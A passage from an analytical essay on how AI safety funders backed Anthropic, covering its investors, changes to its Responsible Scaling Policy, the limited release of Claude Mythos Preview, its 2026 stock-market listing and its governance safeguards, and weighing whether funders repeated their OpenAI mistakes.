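| May 2026 | Private investors | $65 billion | 520 |
| November 2026 | Stock-market listing and a private sale of shares | about $117 billion | 940 |

By Tallinn's standard, Bankman-Fried may have looked like an investor who cared, because he was a prominent donor to effective altruism, the movement that much of AI safety's early funding came from. FTX collapsed seven months later, a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and the bankruptcy estate sold FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. Choosing its first investors gave Anthropic little control over who would own their shares later.

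Anthropic's safety commitments also changed. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, and a pause if the safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it adopted a new version that dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would only leave the field to less careful developers. Two months later, Tallinn also said on Manifold that a company that slows down on its own merely removes itself from the race. The argument may be right, but it applied equally in 2023, so it is also a reason to doubt any single lab's promise to stop.

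Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is evidence for the opposite view. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model because it was unusually good at hacking. Tallinn called the delay the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not restrain themselves. The delay was short, and in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards, but a company that cared only about revenue would probably not have waited.

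Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) put the initial sale at a record $81.3 billion. The banks then bought all the additional shares they were entitled to, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold some of these shares, and Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that values the company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

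In May 2021, it was close to certain that Anthropic would need far richer investors if it succeeded, given the scaling laws and what had happened at OpenAI. Commercial products were more likely than not, since Amodei had already talked about deployment. A stock-market listing or a sale was also likely in the long run, because that is how investors in a private company usually get their money out. Nobody could reasonably have planned for a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The safety policy did not exist yet, so nobody could have foreseen its later changes in detail, but a careful investor would have expected voluntary commitments to weaken under competition.

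### The terms the backers accepted

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Unlike OpenAI in 2021, it has no nonprofit parent and no cap on investors' returns. On paper, this was weaker protection than OpenAI had, because a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance profit against its public purpose, but they can defend almost any reasonable decision, so the duty mainly allows them to put safety ahead of profit and rarely forces them to.

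Tallinn could probably have had a seat on Anthropic's board, but he told Manifold that he didn't want one because it would be a conflict of interest and would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024. His appointment gave the board a member who shared Tallinn's worries, while Tallinn avoided the conflict of interest. But Open Philanthropy was again relying on personal relationships, since it was run by the husband of Anthropic's president.

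In 2023 Anthropic added a more original safeguard by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to elect a growing share of the directors. The prospectus for the 2026 listing also divides the shares into five classes, and Vonk concludes that ordinary investors can buy a share but get little say. Both arrangements protect the company's leaders from investors who want quicker profits, but give the early backers little power over those leaders. Tallinn said in 2026 that individual stakeholders had "less and less voice" as Anthropic grew, and that he had no direct part in delaying Mythos.

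### Whether the second bet repeated the first

It is easy to argue that funders repeated with Anthropic what they had done with OpenAI. They again backed people they knew and trusted, who said that a careful lab had to work with the most powerful models. They again got a board seat for someone close to Open Philanthropy, accepted few published conditions, and saw the lab grow until their money and advice had little influence. They had less excuse in 2021, because they had just seen this happen at OpenAI.

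The defence of Anthropic's funders is that they expected most of this. Anthropic was a company from the beginning, so they knew they were funding one. Tallinn recognised the danger of proliferation. The 2021 investors also owned shares, which became more valuable as the company became more commercial. In that sense, the shares gave them a hedge that the OpenAI grant did not provide.

The hedge may turn out to be very valuable. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. But independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares would have a financial reason to avoid funding work that might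 hurt the company. Staff moves also strengthen the connection between funders and Anthropic. Carlsmith, who led much of Open Philanthropy's research on AI risk, left in 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic.

On the evidence so far, the defence is convincing about money and commerce but weak on control. The 2021 investors had good reason to expect commercial pressure, so protective terms were better value than in 2017. Suppose a condition costs $500,000 to negotiate, as in the earlier invented example. If the chance of serious commercial pressure is 70%, the condition is worth asking for if it would save more than about $714,000 when the pressure comes. An agreement to let outside reviewers examine each new frontier model before its release could plausibly have saved that much. But the founders might have refused and gone to other investors, and Tallinn would then have lost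 the influence he was investing to get.
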